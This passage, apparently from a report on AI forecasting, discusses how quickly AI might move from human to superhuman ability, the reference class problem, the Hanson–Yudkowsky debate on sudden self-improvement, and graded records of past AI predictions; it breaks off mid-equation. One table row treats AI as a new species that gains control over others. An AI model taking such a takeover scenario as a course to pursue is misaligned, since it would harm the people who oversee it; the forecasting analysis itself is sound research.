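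In this example, AI reaches human level at everything in 2035 and surpasses humans at everything in 2040. The gap is 5 years, although the average crossing takes 14. If skill C, the last to reach human level, took 30 years to cross, the gap would be 30 years. In general, the gap is at least the crossing time of the last skill to reach human level, and at most the longest crossing time of any skill. The record of single tasks is therefore consistent with a gap of anywhere from a few years to several decades. To narrow this range, a forecaster would have to know which skills will reach human level last, and programs have not yet mastered those.

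AI's uneven abilities could make the gap between human-level and superhuman AI either short or long. A system whose weakest skill has just reached human level may already be far more capable than any one person. But a system with a high average score can still have serious weaknesses. The researchers whose program first beat the human score on ImageNet found that people mostly confused similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or forgot that a category existed. The program failed at pictures that required an understanding of context, so its better score didn't mean that it could do everything the human annotator could.

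Skill at contests also hasn't carried over directly to research. Asharq Al-Awsat reported after the 2026 IMO that every model in a recent study had scored below 10 percent on 25 unpublished research problems. Research problems can take months and may have no known route to an answer. Yet OpenAI announced Astra's ten mathematical advances within weeks of the contest. Both reports can be true, because the study counted every failure, while a company can announce successes without saying how many problems its model failed to solve. Together they suggest that AI becomes good at mathematical research later than at contests, but perhaps not much later.

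### If AI does the research

People did the research behind every recorded crossing from human level to superhuman. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects technological progress to become ten times as fast once AI can replace human researchers. If AI research sped up by the same factor, the 12 years that chess programs took to go from professional to superhuman would shrink to about 14 months, and the full 49 years to about 5 years. AI Impacts accepts that its intervals would be less informative if AI improved itself in this way.

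DeepMind's AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* doesn't count this as a crossing of the human range, because other programs had reached the level of a weak player decades earlier, but it suggests that such leaps may be more relevant to transformative AI. The final training run was quick, but researchers had needed decades to find the method and build fast enough computers. If AI takes over the search for methods, it will speed up one of those slow steps.

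A tenfold speed-up requires AI to accelerate nearly everything, however. Suppose AI makes four-fifths of the work ten times as fast, while the other fifth, such as building data centers or waiting for long experiments, takes as long as before. The total time falls to

0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10 = 0.28

of what it was, so research goes only about 3.6 times as fast. The 12 years then become a little over 3, and the 49 years become 14. Faster research may also bring diminishing returns. Chess programs gained a roughly steady number of points each year while the computers that ran them became exponentially faster, so ten times the input would not necessarily have made them champions ten times sooner.

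## Which reference class should AI be put in, and how can the choice be tested?

Forecasters have compared AI with inventions, mathematical conjectures, eras of economic growth, animal brains and board games. Their results differ so much that the choice of comparison can matter more than any calculation that follows. Davidson's four classes imply that the chance of human-level AI is at most several percent per decade, while Hanson's comparison with past growth eras suggests that the world economy could one day double every few weeks. Philosophers encountered this problem long before anyone tried to build AI.

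### Venn's consumptive Englishman

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen who move to Madeira are worse off for it, while nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) who move there benefit. The two rates support opposite answers to whether John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, should go.

The two frequencies don't determine Smith's chance of benefiting. Suppose 10,000 Englishmen and 1,000 consumptives have gone to Madeira, and 100 people belong to both groups. All 100 could be among the 900 consumptives who got better, or they could be the 100 who got worse. Both possibilities fit the figures, so Smith's chance could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. This is the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and we can't tell from the frequencies alone which class to use.

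The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1949 that we use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. If there were records of consumptive Englishmen in Madeira, Smith should use those. Without them the rule doesn't help, because neither of the two larger groups lies inside the other. The narrowest class for human-level AI is the class of projects to build it, none of which has succeeded. A class that includes some successes has to be broader, and AI belongs to several such classes.

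In an ideal reference class, the frequency would stay the same however the class was divided. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that nobody can find such a class, or even verify one, with a finite amount of data. Forecasters can't avoid the problem by treating probability as a degree of belief, either. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that theories of probability escape it only if they offer little guidance about what to believe. For example, a theory that only requires a person's beliefs to be consistent allows Smith to follow either frequency.

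### Four classes for AI

| Class | Members | What it suggests about AI | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious research goals | powered flight, fusion power | success often takes many decades and may never come | what happens after success |
| General-purpose technologies | electricity, the internet | decades pass between the invention and its full effects | when AI will match people |
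| Economic revolutions | farming, industry | the economy grows more than a hundred times faster | what causes the change |
| New intelligent species | humans | the newcomer gains control over the others | when it will arrive |

These classes mostly apply to different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Human-level AI could take as long to achieve as other ambitious research goals and then spread as slowly as electricity did. A forecaster has to choose between two classes only when they imply different answers to the same question. For example, general-purpose technologies and economic revolutions both bear on how much AI will speed up growth. American output per person kept growing at about the same rate after factories adopted electric power, whereas Hanson's eras imply that growth would become more than a hundred times faster.

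The classes also differ in size. In principle, there are enough research goals to calculate a frequency. There have been only two or three economic revolutions, and only one species has developed science and built cities, so comparing AI with a new species is an analogy rather than a frequency estimate.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mainly about history, not the technology. They give an early example of a badly chosen reference class. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the pattern. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had plenty of data about coal, but it gave him no reason to think that ideas would grow the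 same way.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog in late 2008 about which reference class AI belongs in, and their posts were later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They disagreed most about whether a single AI system would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

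Hanson distrusted theories invented to explain one distant event, because they are easy to make up and nobody can check them until the event happens. He preferred concepts that had already worked on many familiar cases, and he took his from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. He argued that in those terms AI resembled the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He denied that such comparisons were superficial, because which similarities matter depends on the purpose. For example, we consider a hammer's size and weight to judge whether it will fit in a tool kit, but its color and texture to judge whether it would look good on a wall.

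Hanson also cited the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools, use those to build better tools, and so improve faster and faster. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart's team seemed well placed to pull away from the rest of the world by improving its own tools, if any small group could. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool depends on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a lone AI system would be different.

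Yudkowsky accepted that past cases are the best guide when they share the same causes as the new one and people tend to be too optimistic, as with the textbook committee. He also accepted that engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket without past cases, because they understood each part of the problem precisely. He placed AI in neither group. He thought that when something has new causes, we can only reason about those causes and draw loose conclusions, an approach he called the "weak inside view".

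His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. It had held for decades, but human engineers had designed the chips that whole time. If minds a million times as fast took over the design work, he would expect faster progress, whatever the historical trend. He also pointed out that nobody could have predicted animals from the history of the universe before life, because nothing had yet copied itself and passed on its improvements.

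The history of life shows that old reference classes can fail, but not that they will fail for AI. Yudkowsky's argument that they will relies on a feedback loop. Scientists and farmers increased human knowledge and population, but they didn't redesign the human brain. An AI that improved its own methods of thinking would use the better methods to look for further improvements. He expected this process either to die out quickly or to explode, with little chance of anything in between. His example of the process dying out was EURISKO, a program that improved some of its own rules and then ran out of improvements.

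Yudkowsky also questioned how Hanson had formed his class. Hanson defined the earlier transitions by their sudden increases in growth, so AI belongs with them only if it will cause one too, which was part of what they were arguing about. Hanson put the chance that the pattern would not hold at between one-quarter and one-half. He also conceded that an observer before humans evolved might not have had enough evidence to foresee them.

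Both men made other predictions that now look poor. Hanson expected software copies of human brains to arrive before other human-level AI, probably within two to six decades. Yudkowsky thought different AI systems would find it very hard to share what they had learned, and that improvements would therefore stay within one system. Companies now routinely build products on neural networks that other companies have trained. He also thought programmers were fairly unlikely to push AI steadily toward average human ability while it did little to improve itself, but that is roughly what happened for most of the time since. None of this settles their main disagreement, because no AI system has yet become overwhelmingly powerful, either suddenly or gradually.

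The later post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* points out that a nuclear bomb could devastate the economy in minutes, much faster than any past economic transition, yet nobody would treat the slowness of those transitions as evidence against that danger. It asks what rule tells a forecaster when to extrapolate from economic eras. Hanson could reply that his reference class covers growth, not explosions. But we can exclude bombs with confidence only because we know how they work, so forecasters have to do some reasoning about causes before they extrapolate from past cases.

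### Is AI another electricity?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) class AI with many familiar technologies and reject the comparison with a new species. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the label doesn't mean that AI will have only small effects. They mean it as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI.

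Their argument is mainly about adoption. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates four stages:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as a large language model.
2. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. Early users try it, for example by making simple apps.
4. People and organizations adapt to it, which in this example might lead to software tailored to each user.

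A powerful model can exist for years before the last stage is complete, and tests of the model don't show whether the products are useful. According to a summary on an Aalborg University course page, the conclusion is that the impacts will be gradual, over decades, and that existing institutions can keep people in control.

The history of electricity can therefore help a forecaster estimate how long businesses will take to reorganize around AI, but not when human-level AI will arrive, because electric motors were never getting closer to human ability at any cognitive task. Someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about adoption and still expect human-level AI by 2030.

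The two also make claims about what AI will be able to do. In their essay, they oppose the view of AI as a potential superintelligence, and the magazine Prospect reports that they think AI will probably remain bad at predicting rare events such as revolutions. These claims need evidence about AI systems or about the tasks, because the adoption of electric motors has no bearing on either claim.

The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because we would see a slow start whether AI turned out to be like electricity or like a new species. The critic still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because an abnormal technology makes it more important not to slow down defensive work. The dispute is also partly about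 the word "normal", which, according to a review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, is meant in contrast to the most extraordinary claims about AI.

Whether electricity is a good reference class for AI depends on how much of the delay in adoption AI could remove. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers before electric power paid off, and electric motors could not be used to plan those changes. AI systems can already write software and explain how to use it. If most of the delay comes from work of that kind, better AI will shorten it and electricity is a poor guide, but electricity remains a good guide if most of the delay comes from regulation, distrust and the time it takes to replace equipment.

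In their later guide to the essay, as summarized in daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they struggle to find middle ground with *AI 2027* because the two sides make fundamentally different assumptions about how technology affects society. *AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid progress that Kokotajlo helped write.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky calls this sort of exchange "reference class tennis". One side compares AI to earlier technologies, the other compares it to the arrival of humans, and neither can show that its comparison is better. He thinks an outside view works well when the new case differs from past cases no more than they differ from each other. A planned road usually passes this test because it differs from finished roads in the same ways that they differ from each other. AI is harder to place because many people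 would see a machine that can do research as the odd one out in a list with the airplane and the discovery of how DNA works.

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky objects to people who announce an outside view in order to end an argument. He would accept this only when the evidence is very strong, such as replicated experiments on exactly the point at issue.

In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) recommends that people stop using the term. He had seen people apply it to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, averages of several methods, corrections for bias and the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. The use of "inside view" had broadened too, and he had heard people use both terms for Cotra's model. He estimated that only about 20 percent of uses of "outside view" still involved a reference class.

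Kokotajlo mainly worries that people trust the other methods called "outside view" because reference classes have a good record. Evidence that reference classes improve forecasts doesn't show that a sense of weirdness does. He wants people to say "reference class", "analogy" or "trend" instead of "outside view", and he still recommends each of these methods in the right place. He also disputes the common argument that we must rely on the outside view since nobody has ever seen AI take off, because reference classes would work much better if we had seen it happen many times.

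A reviewer on the same forum thought this advice was too strong, arguing that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" and we don't give up those words. Another reader agreed that the term had made Hanson's comparison with farming and industry sound better supported than it was, but found it useful to keep a broad distinction between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo stood by his advice but called the reviewer's milder version, asking people what they mean by the term, very sensible.

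### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has the best evidence that base rates help even when nobody can say which reference class is right. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency funded tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. These events also fit several reference classes. For example, a president facing mass protests belongs to the classes of all presidents, presidents who have faced protests, and leaders in that region.

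Tetlock's team gave some of the volunteers, chosen at random, less than an hour of training in several techniques, including looking for comparison classes. Over four years, their Brier scores were 6 to 11 percent better than those of volunteers without the training, but the experiment didn't show how much each technique contributed. A later analysis of forecasters' written reasons found that the best forecasters referred to comparison classes more often.

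The Brier score helps explain why a reference class can be useful even when the forecaster is unsure which one to choose. If the true probability of an event is *q* and a forecaster states *p*, the expected penalty for the error is (*p* − *q*)². Suppose the plausible classes for the president's fall give 5, 10 and 15 percent, and the truth is 10. Picking the wrong class adds a penalty of only 0.0025, while overreacting to dramatic news and saying 60 percent adds 0.25. The choice of class matters little here because the classes roughly agree. For AI, plausible classes can give answers from about 1 percent to well over 50 percent for the same period, so a forecaster who picks the wrong one can do as badly as someone who uses none.

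The tournaments also asked mostly about events within the next year or so. Forecasters soon learned whether they had been right, and the underlying causes had little time to change. Over several decades, a reference class may stop being suitable. Tetlock and three colleagues later scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. This suggests that some long-range skill is possible but depends on the subject. Both subjects were chosen because they change slowly.

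Even superforecasters have made wrong short-term forecasts about AI, for example about the cost of the largest training run. Tetlock's results give forecasters good reason to start from a base rate when predicting whether a system will pass some test next year, but much less reason to trust a base rate for the arrival of human-level AI.

### Ways to test a class

A forecaster can start by writing down a rule for which cases belong in the class before looking at any outcomes. One rule might be "every technology that leading scientific journals described as a major goal in 1920". Hanson's rule selects cases by their outcome, since it includes only past increases in growth. It can help estimate how large the next increase will be if there is one, but not how likely one is.

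The class should also include the failures. Hanson thinks that no more than three bursts of mutually improving tools have substantially and permanently changed the world's growth rate. To turn that into a base rate, someone would have to count the failed attempts, like Engelbart's. With three successes, the rate would be 1 percent if there had been 300 attempts and 10 percent if there had been 30.

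Forecasters can test their choice of class by changing it and seeing how much the forecast moves. Hanson's estimate of the next growth rate barely changes when any one past transition is removed, because the past speed-ups are so similar, but it no longer holds if the class is replaced with general-purpose technologies. It is also debatable which early eras belong in the class. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson suggests that even the growth of the universe might count as an era, though he calls the evidence for such early eras very speculative. If reasonable changes to a class move the forecast a great deal, the forecaster should report the whole range of results.

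Another test is to go back to an earlier date and apply the method to the technologies that people then hoped for. Davidson's rule, with his central first-trial probability of 1/300, gives these results (own calculation):

- **Powered flight:** at the end of 1900, counting failures from Cayley's sketch of 1799, a 0.7 percent chance by the end of 1903.
- **The atomic bomb:** at the end of 1938, counting failures from Szilard's idea of 1933, a 2 percent chance by the end of 1945.

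These two apparently bad misses are weak evidence against the rule. The rule implies that roughly one in fifty such hopes will succeed within seven years, and these two are famous because they succeeded. A fair test would need full lists of such hopes for 1900 and 1938, like the one Davidson proposed for 1920.

### Weighing two classes with Bayes' rule

If several classes survive these tests, a forecaster can weight them by how well they predicted what has happened so far. Bayes' rule gives the method:

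new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the class gave to the record

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the forecaster then scales the weights so that they add up to 100 percent.

Take two of Davidson's figures. The class of transformative technologies allows a first-trial probability of at most 1/100, and the class of ambitious technologies suggests at least 1/1,000. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave each figure a weight of 50 percent, and nobody builds human-level AI by the end of 2026. The probability of seventy failures in a row is 99/169, or 0.59, at the higher figure and 999/1,069, or 0.93, at the lower one. The new weight of the higher figure is

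(0.5 × 0.59) ÷ (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.93) ≈ 39 percent.

The chance of success by the end of 2036 is 5.6 percent at the higher figure and 0.9 percent at the lower, so the update reduces the combined forecast from 3.3 to 2.7 percent. Seventy years of failure are only weak evidence for the lower figure over the higher, because success by now was not very likely at either.

Near-term events can help choose between reference classes sooner, as long as the classes give different forecasts for them. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that Hanson could change his mind about intelligence if he saw single, large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. He would also like someone to track the automation of American jobs, which bears on his view too.

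Imagine, as an example, a class of slow research fields that reach 20 percent of their five-year milestones on time, and a class of fast ones that reach 60 percent. A forecaster thinks AI probably belongs with the slow fields and gives them a weight of 75 percent. She lists ten milestones for AI in advance, and five years later AI has reached five of them. The fast class made this result more likely by a factor of

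(0.6<sup>5</sup> × 0.4<sup>5</sup>) ÷ (0.2<sup>5</sup> × 0.8<sup>5</sup>) = 1.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 7.6.

The odds on the slow class fall from 3:1 to 3:7.6, so its weight falls from 75 to 28 percent. If the chance of human-level AI within twenty years is 10 percent under the slow class and 40 percent under the fast class, her forecast rises from 17.5 to 31.5 percent.

This calculation treats the ten milestones as independent. If they all depend on the same trend, such as growth in computation, they might count as only two independent results, one reached and one missed. The factor would then be 1.5, the slow class would keep 67 percent of the weight, and the forecast would rise only to 20 percent. The calculation also assumes that a class that predicts milestones well will predict human-level AI well. Hanson's advice to test ideas on nearby cases supports that assumption, but the assumption would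 fail if the last steps involve a new cause, as Yudkowsky expects.

Bayes' rule also compares only the classes the forecaster has thought of. If AI had reached all ten milestones, the fast class would have received nearly all the weight, even though the probability of that result under the fast class was only 0.6 percent. In that case she should look for a third class.

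## How did predictions made before 2016 turn out?

Past AI forecasts are themselves a reference class. If most of them gave dates that were too early, a new forecast of human-level AI within twenty years might also be too early. Most of the early forecasts that people still quote were spectacularly wrong, so they may not be typical of early forecasts.

### Famous early predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were among the founders of AI research. In a November 1957 speech, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also predicted that by then computers would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

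Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the evidence Simon gave. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another could find proofs of mathematical theorems, and a third played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Simon admitted that successful examples were still very few, but he expected machines to handle the whole range of problems that people can in a "visible future", which he did not date.

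Histories of AI usually cite Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. According to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, Minsky later disputed the quotation, so it is poor evidence of what he believed. In a 1967 textbook, he had predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation, which was also too soon.

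| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | a program fools 30 percent of judges in a short conversation | about 2000 | language models, in the 2020s | over 20 years too early |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | a computer is the best chess player | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | a computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 2026 at the latest | up to 59 years too early |
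| Simon, 1965 | machines can do any human work | 1985 | not yet | at least 41 years too early |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | a machine has average human intelligence | 1978 at the latest | nothing close for decades | over 40 years too early |

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the opposite kind of claim. His criticism of AI is one of the five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014). In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that people rely on experience, bodily skill and a sense of context that programmers can't write down as rules. He was right that programs built from explicit rules would stay far below human level. But neural networks have since learned to hold conversations and recognize objects without anyone writing the rules, so his argument did not apply to all computers. He set no deadline,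 so we can't measure his error in years.

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that chess programs could not yet beat amateurs. Some readers took this criticism as a forecast that programs never would. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him.

Some early forecasts succeeded. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that Russell and Norvig correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. However, their forecast looked only two years ahead, and by AI Impacts' stricter test of ratings, programs did not pass the best human until 2006.

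Lists of bad predictions can't show how often predictions fail. Keenable's list includes only predictions that hadn't come true by their deadlines, so all 29 people on it were wrong. It would leave out someone who expected a machine to need fifty years to master a task that it mastered in five.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and compiled a broader collection of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

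Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year: the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median answer of a group. If someone had given a date only for a weaker or stronger form of AI, he used that date unchanged. Some of these choices matter a great deal. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" might count as predictions fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

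The predicted dates varied widely, commonly differing by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 predictions (36 percent) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem important, yet nobody can prove it wrong during the researcher's career. The data don't establish that motive, since people could also have chosen such dates because they honestly expected AI by then.

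Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22 percent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In its edited version of the data, AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI. If people generally predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, older people would predict much shorter waits, and the correlation would be strongly negative.

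### Corrections to the analysis

Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts made very similar predictions, which suggested that expertise added nothing. By their count, 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts chose dates 16 to 25 years ahead. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet, which recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", not whether an expert had made it. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec appeared in both groups.

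Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) attributes the mistake to a miscommunication about what the data meant, and notes that Grace could find it because he and Armstrong had published the data. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by profession. Here "AGI researchers" means people who work directly on general intelligence.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
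|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, but the table doesn't show which is most accurate. AGI researchers may be optimistic because they know more, or because optimists are more likely to enter their field. The samples are also small. Among people who made predictions from 2000 onward, AI Impacts counted 13 AGI researchers, with a median date of 2033, and 16 other AI researchers, with a median of 2051.

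Armstrong and Sotala also compared fifteen predictions that had already failed with their whole collection. They found that the predicted waits looked much alike in both groups, and inferred that recent predictions probably shared the same errors. The comparison does not support that conclusion. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that failed predictions are a biased sample, because predictions of short waits fail first.

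For example, suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: three for ten years, two for twenty and one for thirty. The failed predictions average about 17 years, compared with 20 for all nine, even though people made the same mix of predictions each time. So if the failed predictions in a real collection look just like the whole collection, newer predictions probably differ from older ones.

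AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, added some predictions and ended up with 65. Predictions from before 2000 gave similar waits to later ones, but all six from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being shorter, the chance that all six would be is (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or 1.6 percent. The earliest public forecasters were therefore probably more optimistic than their successors.

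### What did the early surveys find?

People who chose to make public predictions may have had unusually exciting views. AI Impacts found that similar people, when surveyed, gave dates roughly a decade later than those in public predictions.

In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show intelligence at adult human level. Nobody chose 5 years, one chose 10, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, print these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people.

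The median answer in Michie's survey was fifty years, or 2022, which was too early. But his respondents were far more cautious than the famous forecasters of their time. Only 18 of the 62, or 29 percent, chose twenty years or less. Michie offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so the median could have been somewhat earlier if he had included one, such as thirty.

In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said it would take more than fifty years, and another fifty said it would never happen. Only nine expected it within 25 years. If machines reach that level before 2056, most of the voters will have been too pessimistic.

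Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents for the years by which machines would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of matching a typical person in most professions, assuming no major disruption to science.

| Group | Responses | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
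| Participants in AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on the AGI conferences, whose participants supplied 42 percent of the responses. The other groups' medians were eight to ten years later. The overall medians for a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance were 2022 and 2075. The year 2022 passed without such machines, but this hardly counts against the respondents, since an event with a 10 percent chance usually doesn't happen.

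Müller and Bostrom's question about research approaches is easier to grade. They asked which approaches might contribute most to such machines and let respondents choose several. Cognitive science came first, with 48 percent. Artificial neural networks got 40 percent, faster hardware 37 percent and large datasets 36 percent. Those last three together produced most of the progress of the next decade, but each was chosen by fewer than half of the respondents.

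### How accurate were the futurists?

Broader technology forecasts have more outcomes to grade. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil described the worlds of 2009 and 2019 in detail. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong split the 2009 forecast into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade each as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Graders later did the same with 105 statements about 2019, and Slashdot reported the full breakdown.

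Kurzweil was famous for his predictions, so he may not be typical of people who think about the future. For a different sample, Holden Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction. Arb used only their nonfiction. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) concludes that the three were neither great nor terrible at predicting.

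The table includes undecided and ambiguous predictions in the total, and combines "weakly true" with "true" and "weakly false" with "false". The percentages for the three writers are calculated from the counts in Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* for predictions at least thirty years ahead.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil for 2009, Armstrong's nine volunteers | 10 | 42% | 46% |
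| Kurzweil for 2009, a separate group of volunteers | 10 | 30% | 57% |
| Kurzweil for 2019, 34 volunteers | 20 | 24% | 67% |
| Asimov | 30 or more | 35% | 44% |
| Clarke | 30 or more | 40% | 46% |
| Heinlein | 30 or more | 28% | 61% |

Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate over twenty years than over ten. Graders gave especially low marks to his predictions about virtual reality, such as that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images. His prediction about chess was more accurate. According to a commenter on Armstrong's post, he predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the best human player in 1998, and one did in 1997.

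The graders often disagreed. The two groups that graded the 2009 predictions differed by 12 percentage points on the share that were right. For the 2019 predictions, graders scored each statement from 1 to 5, and the standard deviation of a statement's grades averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if all graders agreed, about 1.4 if their grades were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half chose each extreme. They were unanimous on only five statements, which they called false. Kurzweil graded himself much more generously, rating 127 of 147 predictions as right in one count.

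Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, rates Kurzweil's predictions only 7 percent accurate. He graded a different set, taken from a list on Wikipedia, so his figure doesn't directly contradict the others. He also gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent. He thinks the poor forecasters applied one big idea to everything and didn't study their past mistakes, while better ones knew their subjects in depth. But he chose the better forecasters from memory, so he may have remembered them because they were right.

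A percentage of correct predictions means little unless we know how hard they were. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* had graders ignore difficulty, so a prediction that people will breathe oxygen would count as much as a surprising success. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, mainly for very conservative predictions. Arb therefore rated difficulty as well as accuracy. On the harder predictions, leaving out ambiguous results, Asimov was right 48 percent of the time, Clarke 58 percent and Heinlein 6 percent. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

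Karnofsky considers these records good enough to take long-range forecasts seriously. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* describes Luu's objection that Karnofsky read the Kurzweil scores too generously. They disagree partly about what the scores should measure. If half of someone's surprising predictions come true, the predictions are useful to a reader who gives each an even chance but harmful to one who treats them as near certainties.

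The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener illustrate the difference. By Karnofsky's account, a 2002 paper judged about 45 percent of the forecasts in their 1967 book *The Year 2000* to be accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, who examined some of them in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), interprets the two as having been 90 to 95 percent confident. At 95 percent confidence, their average Brier score would be

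0.45 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.95 − 0)² ≈ 0.50,

twice as bad as the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50 percent every time.

### Has AI always been twenty years away?

Past predictions of when AI would arrive varied more than skeptics often suggest. They argue that a new forecast of twenty years means nothing because AI has been twenty years away since the 1950s. Dates about twenty years ahead were the most common in the MIRI collection, but about two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that range. The median answer from Michie's respondents was fifty years, and most of the audience in 2006 expected AI to take more than fifty years or never arrive.

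Even if forecasters had always said twenty years, it would not follow that AI is far away. Bayes' rule shows how much a forecast should change our minds. Let "near" mean that human-level AI will arrive within twenty years, and "far" that it won't:

new odds that AI is near = old odds × (chance of the forecast if AI is near ÷ chance of the forecast if AI is far)

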